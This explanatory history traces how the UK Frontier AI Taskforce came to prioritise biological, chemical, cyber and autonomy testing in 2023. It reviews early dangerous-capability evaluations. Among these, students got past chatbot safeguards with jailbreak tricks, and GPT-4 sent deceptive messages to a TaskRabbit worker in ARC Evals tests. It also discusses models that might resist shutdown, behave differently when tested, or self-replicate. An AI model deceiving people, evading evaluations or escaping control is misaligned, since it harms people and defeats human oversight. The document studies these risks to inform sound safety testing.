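# How the UK Frontier AI Taskforce Chose Its First Testing Priorities in 2023

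## The Taskforce, and what it means to test a model for danger

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government body that began testing the most advanced artificial intelligence models in 2023 for their capacity to do serious harm. Its researchers and outside partners looked mainly at whether a model could help somebody carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and whether it could pursue a task for long stretches without direction. A smaller part of the work dealt with harm to society, such as bias. The Taskforce existed for a little over six months before it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023. The institute has called itself the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025, according to a note at the top of its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

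### A start-up inside a ministry

The Taskforce began as a plan to help the UK build and adopt AI, rather than to test it. The government mentioned it in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy, and on 24 April committed an initial £100 million to what it then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system that a developer trains on a large amount of text, images or other data and that can then do many different jobs; examples at the time included ChatGPT and Google Bard. According to the government's 24 April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go into infrastructure for such models and procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety mattered in this plan largely because businesses and the public would adopt only what they trusted. The release contains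 nothing about weapons, cyber-attacks or humans losing control of models.

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government, but a closing note explained that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. It was functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the Accounting Officer, the official who answers to Parliament for the money. DSIT ministers answered for the rest. The Treasury's spending controls and the department's rules on conflicts of interest applied as usual. In a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, added that a Senior Responsible Officer in DSIT oversaw the civil servants who worked beside the researchers. These descriptions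 suggest that the Taskforce was not a separate legal body, though this is not stated directly in any of the documents.

Unusually, the chair reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The UK government's June 2023 press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, also said that he and his team would have "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly, on the model of the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. It did not specify which decisions, so the formal structure does not show whether the chair, his researchers, the ministers or the Prime Minister's office set the testing priorities.

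The Taskforce also could not order a company to hand over a model. It relied on AI companies' commitment to give it early or priority access. Its successor had no such power either. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body that is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for whether a company releases a model. The Frontier AI Taskforce justified government testing by arguing that, without a neutral third party, the companies would be "marking their own homework".

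In November the UK government cited the £100 million as evidence that Britain was funding AI safety more heavily than any other country. But in September Camrose was still describing three jobs for the Taskforce: safety research, strengthening the country's AI capability, and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. Only the safety research passed to AISI, while the other two jobs stayed in DSIT as policy work. Neither the April release nor the November paper divides the £100 million among these purposes, so it is only an upper limit on what the government had set aside for testing.

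The main dates of 2023 are these:

- 24 April: the government announces the £100 million.
- 18 June: it names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair.
- 4 September: it publishes five objectives for an international AI Safety Summit.
- 7 September: it renames the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the first progress report comes out.
- 26 October: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute, a date that the Technology Secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, gave to a House of Lords committee a week later.
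- 30 October: the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) publishes its second progress report.
- 1 and 2 November: the summit meets at Bletchley Park, and on its second day the Taskforce becomes AISI.

### Why anyone has to test

The Taskforce's new name includes the term "frontier AI". *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI because a better one appears, even if the model itself hasn't changed. In late 2023 the term mostly meant large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

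Programmers can say what ordinary software will do because they wrote the instructions, whereas the developer of a language model specifies a learning process. The model first learns to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, then trains on smaller, chosen sets of data that shape its behaviour. The result is hundreds of billions of numbers, and the developer cannot tell from them what the model can do. More computing power predictably improves next-word prediction, but the UK government's paper stresses that nobody can reliably predict which particular skills will come with it. Testers therefore have to try a new model to find out whether it can troubleshoot a laboratory experiment or find a weakness in a program.

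An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluations most relevant to the Taskforce look for dangerous capabilities, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines as abilities to cause significant harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it has the ability. Failing doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have worded the request badly or not given the model a tool it needed. Users also often find abilities in released models that testing before release missed. For these reasons, AISI refused from the start to certify any system as safe.

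Red-teaming is the less scripted kind of evaluation. Experts in a field probe the model as an adversary would, testing what it can do and, separately, whether its safeguards stop it from helping. A red team that reported only refusals would miss part of the risk, because a model that declines to describe an attack may still be able to describe it, and a "jailbreak" (a prompt worded to get round the safeguards) can make it do so.

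The discussion paper sorts the dangers into three categories. Misuse means a person using a model to cause harm, for example through a cyber-attack, a chemical or biological weapon, or a disinformation campaign. Societal harms include bias, a degraded information environment and disruption of work, and can occur without anyone intending harm. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, and experts disagree most about this category.

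Testers can address the last heading by measuring a model's autonomy. On its own, a language model answers a request with text and stops. Developers can wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which prompts the model to draw up a plan, gives it the steps one at a time, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. The combination, called an AI agent, can take long sequences of actions towards a goal without a person involved. In 2023 such agents performed poorly, and they got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves and failed at crucial steps.

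According to the UK government, people could lose control of AI in two ways. They might hand over more and more decisions, because it is cheaper or because their competitors do, until taking them back becomes too hard. Or AI systems might act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. A test of autonomous replication checks whether a model can obtain resources, copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. This helps assess the ability to reduce human control, but reveals little about disposition and nothing about the gradual handover of decisions. The paper reported that no system of the time could replicate in this way and called the risk of a catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and hotly disputed. In October 2025 the head of MI5, quoted by the House of Lords Library, still placed autonomous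 systems that evade human control among potential future risks.

### What a model knows, what it adds, what it does alone

The easiest test to run is an exam. Testers write a set of questions on a subject such as microbiology, give it to several models and count the correct answers. In the first full account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave an example with 101 such questions, on which accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for models from 2021 to 60 per cent for those from 2023. An exam like this is quick to repeat and good for tracking a trend, and its results can help expert red-teamers decide what to investigate. But it is weak evidence of danger, because the same facts may be available through a web search, and a person who has them still has to do the laboratory work, where much of the difficulty lies.

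Measuring uplift is meant to address the first of those objections. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have, so measuring it requires comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. A model that only repeats what any search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming the transcript looks. A model that is often wrong may even leave a novice worse off. But a model can also look at a failed attempt and suggest what to change, which a list of search results does not do. In October 2023 the UK government conceded that studies of chemical and biological risk had not yet controlled for web search, which meant that nobody had properly measured uplift, the quantity that mattered most for misuse.

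An invented example shows how the measure works and why it is hard to obtain. Two hundred novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, 100 using web search and 100 using a model. Ten succeed with web search, and 15 succeed with the model.

uplift = (15 ÷ 100) ÷ (10 ÷ 100) = 1.5

The model appears to make success 50 per cent more likely, but chance could explain the difference. If the model had no effect and one novice in eight would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still produce a gap of five or more successes in about one trial in three. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from roughly 0.7, which would mean the model hinders people, to roughly 3.2, which would mean it triples their chances. A trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 15 per cent. With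 20 in each group, the same rates amount to two successes against three, so one person's performance on the day can decide the result.

A small trial that finds no clear difference does not show that the model is harmless, because it would probably have missed a real effect of this size. The ratio also leaves out the starting success rate. An increase from 10 successes in a hundred to 15 and one from 2 in a million to 3 are both an uplift of 1.5, and a government would want to know which it was facing.

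Some tests measure what a model can do without a human user. Testers give an agent a goal and some tools, then record how far it gets and how often someone has to step in to help. The AI Safety Institute described an agent that was told only to steal a volunteer student's login details. It planned a phishing attack, researched the student and drafted the email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. Partial results like this are useful because they show which step a better model would have to master. They cannot replace an uplift study, because an agent that gets stuck on a sign-up form may still greatly help a criminal who can fill in the form himself. An uplift study can also miss a risk, since a model that adds little to an expert's work may do that work many times over once it can run unattended.

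### A choice without a published ranking

The Taskforce showed its priorities through the areas its reports mentioned, the partners and advisers it took on, and the demonstrations it prepared for Bletchley, but it gave little explanation for them. In its first progress report, it wrote that a system approaching human skill at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that one better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. These are reasons to test both areas, but they don't explain why those areas should come before others, such as disinformation.

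Later documents do not fill this gap. In November the UK government published a numbered list of four areas that the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) early evaluations would probably cover: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, system security, and loss of control. It did not say that the list was in order of importance. Under dual-use capabilities, it mentioned persuasion and large-scale disinformation as well as cyber-crime and biological or chemical science. By February 2024 AISI had narrowed its misuse work to two streams, chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. It wrote that these "have been identified" as carrying the risk of large-scale harm, but did not say who identified them or what they compared them with.

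The same document gives two criteria for the initial agenda. The risks had to be significant and plausible, and AISI had to have the expertise in-house or be able to find a partner who had it. This is the closest thing to an official explanation, but it appeared five months after the Taskforce announced its first partners and describes an agenda already in place. No published ranking of the risks has turned up, so the reasons have to be inferred from reports, speeches, partnerships and dates. The two criteria make this harder, because an area could have been chosen for its danger or because somebody already knew how to test for it, and either reason would have led the Taskforce to much the same partners.

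## March to August 2023: how extreme risks reached the Prime Minister's agenda

By March 2023 the British government had named AI-assisted biological threats and human extinction as risks to watch, but it had not connected either to the Taskforce. By mid-June Sunak was presenting the Taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety, and he had chosen a chair who had warned in print that AI might destroy the human race. The public record shows when this change happened more clearly than who caused it.

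### Extreme risks in the March white paper

The government set out its AI policy on 29 March in a white paper, a formal statement of plans that often comes before legislation. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, each in its own field. Ministers wanted more evidence before they legislated, and they thought it premature to take specific regulatory action on large language models. They did raise the possibility of requiring developers to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

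Six hypothetical cases illustrated the risks: deepfake pornography, an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, biased credit scoring, household devices that gather private data, disinformation, and cyber-attacks. Of these, only cyber-attacks became one of the Taskforce's main test areas. The worry was that language models let hackers with little technical skill produce phishing campaigns that deliver malware.

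The more extreme risks came much later in the document, in a box about a proposed "central risk function", a unit inside government that would identify, prioritise and monitor AI risks that no single regulator covered. The government gave two examples of the "high impact but low probability" risks the unit would cover, AI biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to match people at most intellectual work. The examples took up only half a sentence in a long paper, but they came before all the warnings and meetings of that spring described below, so none of those can have introduced the government to these risks. Still, a reader in March would have had little reason to expect biosecurity, which ministers had just classed as low probability, to be near the top of a government testing programme by the autumn.

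The white paper made the central risk function responsible for ranking the dangers. It discussed the Taskforce in a different part, as a way to help build British capability in foundation models and secure their benefits. Camrose told the UK Parliament on 19 September that his department had now established the risk function, and that it would draw on expertise from the Taskforce among others. By then the Taskforce had already announced its first partners. The risk function may have started work before Camrose mentioned it, but the dates suggest that the Taskforce chose its areas without a ranking from it.

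### From Hogarth's essay to the extinction statement

On 13 April the *Financial Times* published Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). Hogarth, then a private investor with no government role, wrote that he had put money into more than 50 AI start-ups and that what he had seen worried him. He used "God-like AI" to mean AGI, and warned that it "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in a 2023 Longreads summary). He wanted the companies to cooperate instead of racing, accept some government oversight, and spend more on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He also urged legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath, according to a column carried by Today in the Markets, and proposed an international agency for AGI research modelled on CERN, the particle physics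 laboratory.

When the government announced the £100 million eleven days later, it took up none of this. Early commentators saw the taskforce as an industrial project. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described a body dedicated to sovereignty and competitiveness. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), expected it to develop models that would rival ChatGPT, although the government had promised the money only for infrastructure and public procurement. Neither foresaw that the taskforce would test other developers' models for danger.

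The tone had changed a month later, when Sunak met the heads of the three leading AI companies on 24 May. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Reuters, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits*, 2023). In a joint statement after the meeting, the four men said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", without saying who had raised which (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). The companies agreed to work with the Taskforce, though mainly on Sunak's ambitions for British AI capability and better public services. The statement also gave the Taskforce the role of developing approaches to AI safety that would inform other countries.

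Six days later, on 30 May, all three company heads signed a single-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement, quoted in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, but leaders from Meta had not. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, for the *New York Times*.

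The many signatories gave the statement political weight, but it contained no advice on what a government should test. They did not describe how AI might cause extinction. They mentioned pandemics only to show how seriously governments should take the problem, and did not claim that AI would help anyone start one.

### Sunak takes up the warning

On 7 June, as Sunak visited Washington, the government announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. It cited the statement in its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, writing that dozens of experts had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". This was a loose paraphrase, because the signatories had compared how much priority the risks deserved, while the government's wording could suggest that AI would do the same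 kind of damage. Still, it is direct evidence that the warning had reached the people writing the Prime Minister's announcements. Hassabis and Amodei both supplied supportive quotations.

On 7 June the government still described the Taskforce as it had in April, as a body to help "build and adopt" safe AI. Opening London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, presented the same money as safety funding, saying that with "£100 million for our expert taskforce" Britain was devoting more to AI safety than any other government. He also said that the "very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers to people's values and freedoms and about "the most extreme risks of all". He did not give a speech wholly about AI and its risks until October.

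In the Tech Week speech, the government also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, partly to help build better evaluations. The Taskforce's testing would depend on this promise. In April the government had said nothing about evaluating models. The promise was loosely worded, since early access would naturally mean seeing a model before the public did, but a company could offer priority access to a model already on sale. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share, and that they had yet to deliver it.

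### April and June compared

Hogarth's appointment followed on 18 June. Its announcement described the taskforce quite differently from the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published eight weeks earlier.

| | Funding announcement, 24 April | Hogarth's appointment, 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | "Sovereign" capability and wide adoption of safe, reliable models | Safety research, alongside building British capability |
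| Reason for safety work | Businesses and the public must trust AI before they will adopt it | AI has risks that need research and international "guardrails" |
| Part played by AI companies | Their experts join a government-industry taskforce | They also give early or priority access to models |
| Next milestone | First public-service pilots within six months | The global AI safety summit |
| Particular dangers named | None | None |

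The change was one of emphasis, since the April text already included safety. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said then that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of AI systems, and that the Taskforce would prioritise this as a way to win public trust. By June the UK government was treating the risks as a subject for research in their own right, and Hogarth described AI safety as a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". The government also kept its earlier aims, and Chloe Smith, who was Technology Secretary that June, still spoke of using AI to deliver growth.

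The government did not mention Hogarth's essay when it announced his appointment. It presented him as an entrepreneur, an investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report. His investments were a qualification but also a problem, so he agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. Someone in Downing Street had very likely read the essay before he was appointed, since it was prominent and dealt with the subject of the job. But whether he was chosen because of the essay, in spite of it, or for his knowledge of the industry can only be inferred.

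In April, the government appointed Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, to advise the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary on developing the Taskforce until it had a chair. The announcements don't describe his advice. The last row of the table matters most for the testing priorities because it shows that by June the government had put safety first but still hadn't named a particular danger.

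### Threats the state already planned for

Other parts of government had been working on the threat of biological attack for years without prompting from AI companies. On 12 June, the day of Sunak's Tech Week speech, the UK government laid a new biological security strategy before Parliament. It replaced a 2018 strategy that listed a deliberate biological attack, by a state or terrorists, among the gravest biological risks. In a written statement to Parliament, *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023*, Deputy Prime Minister Dowden (2023) named three aims: preparing for future pandemics, strengthening defences against biological weapons, and reducing the risk of accidents.

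The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) said a terrorist group was likely to carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. It repeated this judgement from the Integrated Review, the 2021 foreign and defence policy paper that ministers had updated in 2023. The judgement covers all four kinds of weapon together, so it does not give the likelihood of a biological attack, and it does not depend on AI.

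The strategy's short passage on deliberate misuse warns that the spread of information online and the growing number of skilled researchers able to do high-risk experiments had blurred the line between research for good and research that could cause harm. One of its examples is the horsepox virus, which had been extinct until researchers recreated it in 2018 from DNA sequence information. This concern is very close to the later worry that language models might make such information easier to find and, more importantly, easier to use, but the passage does not mention AI.

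The strategy's opening chapters present AI as an opportunity. Companies that used AI to discover drugs had 18 products in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020, and the government hoped that Britain's AI sector would help produce better detection systems, vaccines and treatments. The clinical trials figure came from the *State of AI* report for 2022, so the government was citing Hogarth's work as evidence of what AI could do for medicine six days before he became chair. But in its references, the strategy also cited a 2022 paper that listed the irresponsible application of AI to biology as a risk, according to The Stack's *Far from watertight UK’s new biosecurity strategy has major gaps*.

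The National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies it prepares for, followed in August. It classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure, rather than a sudden emergency such as a cyber-attack on infrastructure or an attack with chemical or biological weapons. Because the register came out after the summit announcement and Hogarth's appointment, it is better evidence of how officials classified AI that summer than of why Sunak had acted in June.

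### Company leaders or security planners

One reading of these months is that company leaders and safety researchers set the agenda, and there is good evidence for it. The government cited the extinction statement when it announced the summit. Five days later, Sunak cited the "pioneers" in the speech in which he relabelled the £100 million. He had met three of the most important signatories in the week before they signed. He also depended on their three companies for access to their models, which gave the companies a practical say in what the Taskforce could do, whatever he thought of their warnings.

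But the order of events does not prove that the warnings caused the change. Governments were also discussing AI with each other, including at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May, and ministers had economic reasons to want Britain to lead on AI safety. Sunak told his Tech Week audience that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Much of his government's announcement of the AI safety summit was about OpenAI and Anthropic opening London offices and Palantir choosing Britain for its European AI headquarters. This ambition helps explain why a Prime Minister would welcome the warnings, but not why his officials would test for one danger before another.

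The warnings also don't explain why the Taskforce gave so much attention to less apocalyptic cyber-attacks. Hogarth's essay and the extinction statement were about AI that might escape human control or end humanity. If the Taskforce had simply turned them into a list of tests, autonomy and loss of control would probably have come first.

The alternative reading, that ministers extended security concerns they already had, explains these areas better. The government had written about AI-assisted hacking and AI biosecurity in March, before the warnings, and had been planning against biological attack since at least 2018. National security was also among the risks Sunak discussed with the companies in May. Camrose's later wording is a small piece of further evidence. As an example of the risks the summit would consider, he gave "the proliferation of access to information which could undermine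 biosecurity". In June, the biological security strategy had used nearly the same words, "the proliferation of information online". People who work on biosecurity often talk in these terms, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that an existing concern was shaping how ministers described the new one.

This reading lacks a documented link between the security planners and the Taskforce before September. The strategy gave the job of coordinating biological security to a unit in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, while the Taskforce belonged to DSIT. None of the announcements about the Taskforce from April to June mentions an intelligence agency or a biosecurity official. Such contacts may well have existed anyway, since governments rarely publicise them.

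The public warnings and the meetings with company heads probably explain why safety overtook adoption as a priority within a few weeks, and why Sunak gave it his personal attention. The state's existing fears explain the choice of biological and cyber misuse much better. Hogarth's team probably made that choice in the eleven weeks between his appointment and the first progress report, when they also had to consider which dangers anyone yet knew how to test for.

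## The dangerous-capability tests that existed by summer 2023

When Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, nobody had a settled method for testing whether a language model was dangerous. Researchers had published an argument for doing such tests, OpenAI had described how it tested GPT-4, and a few small teams had tested models on biology, chemistry and autonomous tasks. Nearly all of this work had appeared since March. A new government team could copy some of it and commission more, but the methods were much better for some risks than for others, and the best methods were not for the risks people feared most.

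### Nine capabilities to look for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May, made the fullest argument for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors included academics such as Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies whose heads met Sunak that month. They observed that researchers already measured models for gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the copying of protected text, but had very few tests for the ability to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a war between states.

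They listed nine dangerous capabilities, without claiming that the list was complete and without ranking them:

- Cyber-offence: finding weaknesses in computer systems, writing code that exploits them, and avoiding detection once inside.
- Deception: making people believe false statements, and keeping track of what to withhold from them.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they would not otherwise do.
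- Political strategy: planning how somebody could gain and use political influence.
- Weapons acquisition: helping somebody obtain an existing weapon or build a new one, including a biological weapon.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or making the people who build dangerous ones much more productive.
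- Situational awareness: telling training, testing and public use apart, which would let a model behave differently in each.
- Self-proliferation: escaping from the computer it runs on, earning money and using it to run more copies. This is close to what other researchers called autonomous replication.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something harmful, such as write a working cyber-attack. What Shevlane and colleagues called an alignment evaluation tests whether it would do harm of its own accord, for example by resisting being switched off or pursuing goals its users never gave it. A model with bad tendencies can't do much harm without the skills, but a skilled model is a risk even if its tendencies are good, because a criminal might get round its safeguards.

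"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed a cautious rule for combining tests of a model's abilities with tests of its dispositions. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Testers who follow this rule can raise an alarm about a model without first working out what it is disposed to do.

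According to the paper, alignment evaluations would probably be the hardest to build. If a model writes that it does not object to being shut down, testers learn only that it produces that sentence, not what it would do with a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. A model with situational awareness could also behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. The paper suggested ways to learn more, such as tempting a model into misbehaviour with a trap or inspecting its internal workings, but these were research projects that a ministry could not simply buy.

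Tests for dangerous capabilities were under way by summer 2023. Shevlane and colleagues named four pieces of early work: tests of self-proliferation on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, tests of GPT-4's skill in cyber operations, a test of whether GPT-4 could buy certain chemicals, and a Google DeepMind project on manipulation. All but the manipulation project fall in areas the Taskforce later concentrated on. We can only infer that Hogarth's team worked from this list, but anyone who asked the three companies for advice that summer would probably have come across its ideas.

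The paper also contains a practical argument for government involvement, though it does not present it as one. It warns that a set of questions designed to detect weapons knowledge is itself hazardous, because somebody could use it to train a model in that knowledge. Published results could also point an enemy towards a new method of attack. University researchers normally publish their tests so that others can check them, but a government body with secure premises and cleared staff can keep them secret. This advantage is largest for tests of weapons knowledge and smallest for tests of something like bias.

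### Biology and chemistry: alarming answers, no proper comparison

The usual way to test a model's knowledge of weapons in early 2023 was to have an expert or a beginner question a chatbot and to record its answers. OpenAI used this method across the widest range of subjects. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, included a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what its developer did about them. From August 2022, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields from chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk to education and law to probe the model. They tested early versions, including one with few safety measures.

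The experts covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They researched a set of questions using GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that the research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to make a weapon, since that also takes materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to obtain. But GPT-4 could collect public information that was difficult to find and explain it to a non-expert, which OpenAI thought would most help people without scientific training.

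This comparison came closer to measuring uplift than any other work on weapons available that summer, but it was informal. The red-teamers chose the questions themselves and already knew the field, so their experience is weak evidence of how a novice would do with either tool.

Anthropic examined one field in much more depth. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) described six months of work in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. They first defined which information, in which combinations, would be dangerous, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be. Accuracy and frequency matter because an attacker needs many correct pieces in a row, so one dangerous answer among a dozen wrong ones is not much use. The experts then learned to converse with the model and get around its safeguards, using a secure connection without the public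 version's monitoring. The company used their findings to build quantitative tests that it could repeat on later models.

The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas they studied, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged that, compared with internet access alone, a model without safeguards could speed up someone's misuse of biology and let them do things they otherwise could not. It thought both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and that the risks might become real in two or three years.

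This was serious work, but outsiders could not check it. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, including which questions the experts asked and how often the model answered them well. It compared the model with the internet in its conclusion, but reported no group of people working with the internet alone, and listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Anthropic also sold the model it was testing, so this was a case of what the Taskforce later called companies "marking their own homework", though a company can gain from appearing responsible as well as from appearing safe.

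*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) was easier to understand but much weaker as evidence. The paper, released in June, describes a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students and instructors without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named pathogens that experts also worry about, described in general terms how scientists produce such viruses, and suggested where a person without laboratory skills might look for help. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met none.

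In their abstract, Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such agents "widely accessible" once scientists had credibly identified them. The method they described supports a weaker conclusion. They called it a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, kept no detailed records, and based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. The chatbots left out an important technical obstacle to one of the routes they described, and Soice and colleagues acknowledged that no chatbot could yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

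The exercise had no control group, and its set-up made it impossible to reconstruct one afterwards. Each group had a single computer for the chatbots, but its members could also use search engines on their own devices. The reports therefore can't show how much the participants got from the chatbots and how much they found, or could have found, on the web. The exercise does show fairly well that the chatbots' safeguards at the time were easy to get round, since that finding doesn't depend on a comparison with search engines.

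The best-known work on chemistry demonstrated what an agent could do, without a comparison group of people using web search. In the April paper *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) described an agent that combined language models with web search, technical documentation and laboratory equipment to plan and carry out chemical experiments. They also checked how it responded to requests for harmful substances. Soice and colleagues cited the paper to support their worry that untrained people might gain abilities that had belonged to specialists.

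None of these three projects had a control group with web search, and OpenAI had only its informal comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a paper from June 2023, called it an open question whether the language models of the time taught dangerous subjects any better than a search engine did. It also gave reasons they might come to do so. A model can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner, and point out something the beginner did not know to ask about. The last could matter a great deal, because one suggested reason for the failure of a Japanese cult's biological weapons programme is that its lead scientist misunderstood something basic.

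To settle the question, a government team would have had to commission a controlled uplift study. RAND (2024) later ran one on models from the summer of 2023, with randomly assigned teams, and Anthropic eventually compared novices in a similar way. In mid-2023 the Taskforce could copy the expert questioning immediately, but the comparison ministers needed to judge how worried to be did not yet exist.

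Some people were asking for a public body to do this testing. Soice and colleagues wanted outside specialists in biological risk to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. Anthropic called for impartial third parties to run national security tests, and wrote that governments were "naturally familiar" with the field. It was already briefing governments on its findings, but did not name the governments.

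### Cyber: modest results from a promising field

OpenAI's experts also tested GPT-4 on cyber-attacks. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model was not vastly better than its predecessors, but it continued a trend towards making some steps of an attack cheaper. One was social engineering, or tricking people into handing over information or access. GPT-4 could also explain some of the weaknesses in a program if the code was short enough for it to process at once, but it did poorly at writing code to exploit them. OpenAI also noted that people who used GPT-4 to write ordinary software might accidentally end up with insecure code.

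*Model evaluation for extreme risks* includes finding a weakness, exploiting it, moving through a network and remaining hidden in its definition of cyber-offence. The experts had tested separate parts of such an attack, but nobody had shown that a model could do all four in sequence. OpenAI also did not define how good a model would have to be at any of these steps before the company held back a release.

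Cyber was still a reasonable choice for a new team despite the modest result, because hacking is much easier to test directly than biology. Testers can set up an isolated computer with a known weakness and see whether the model gets in, which gives a yes-or-no answer without hurting anyone. In biology, responsible testers can't run the dangerous experiment to its end, so they must use a substitute, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory task, and experts must judge what the result implies. Hackers and defenders had also long trained on deliberately vulnerable systems, and a British team could adapt those exercises for language models without waiting for a new method.

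### Autonomy: twelve tasks and a way to score them

ARC Evals had come closest to a dangerous-capability test that another team could repeat. It was the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, and later became a separate organisation called METR. The Taskforce named it as a partner in September 2023. The team looked mainly at models that might try to seize power on their own, rather than models that might help a criminal, according to the interview with its leader, Barnes, in *Crash Testing GPT-4*.

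ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude before the companies released them widely. It tested whether GPT-4, running as an agent with a small amount of money and access to a cloud computer, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. OpenAI reported the team's conclusion that the model was probably not yet capable of this. ARC Evals tested earlier versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released.

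In one episode from these tests that became famous, the testers had GPT-4 write messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs, and some of the messages were deceptive. Shevlane and colleagues cited it as an example of how a test can affect people who have not agreed to take part. The episode is a poor measure of the model's abilities because it was a single exchange. In early versions of the method, the testers could also step in to fix small problems, so it does not show that the model could have managed the whole episode alone.

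Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) later described the method properly in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They set out to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation", their term for the ability to replicate and to cope with unfamiliar problems in the outside world. Letting a model try this for real would be dangerous if it succeeded and uninformative if it failed at the first step, so they chose 12 smaller tasks that an agent would need to complete along the way.

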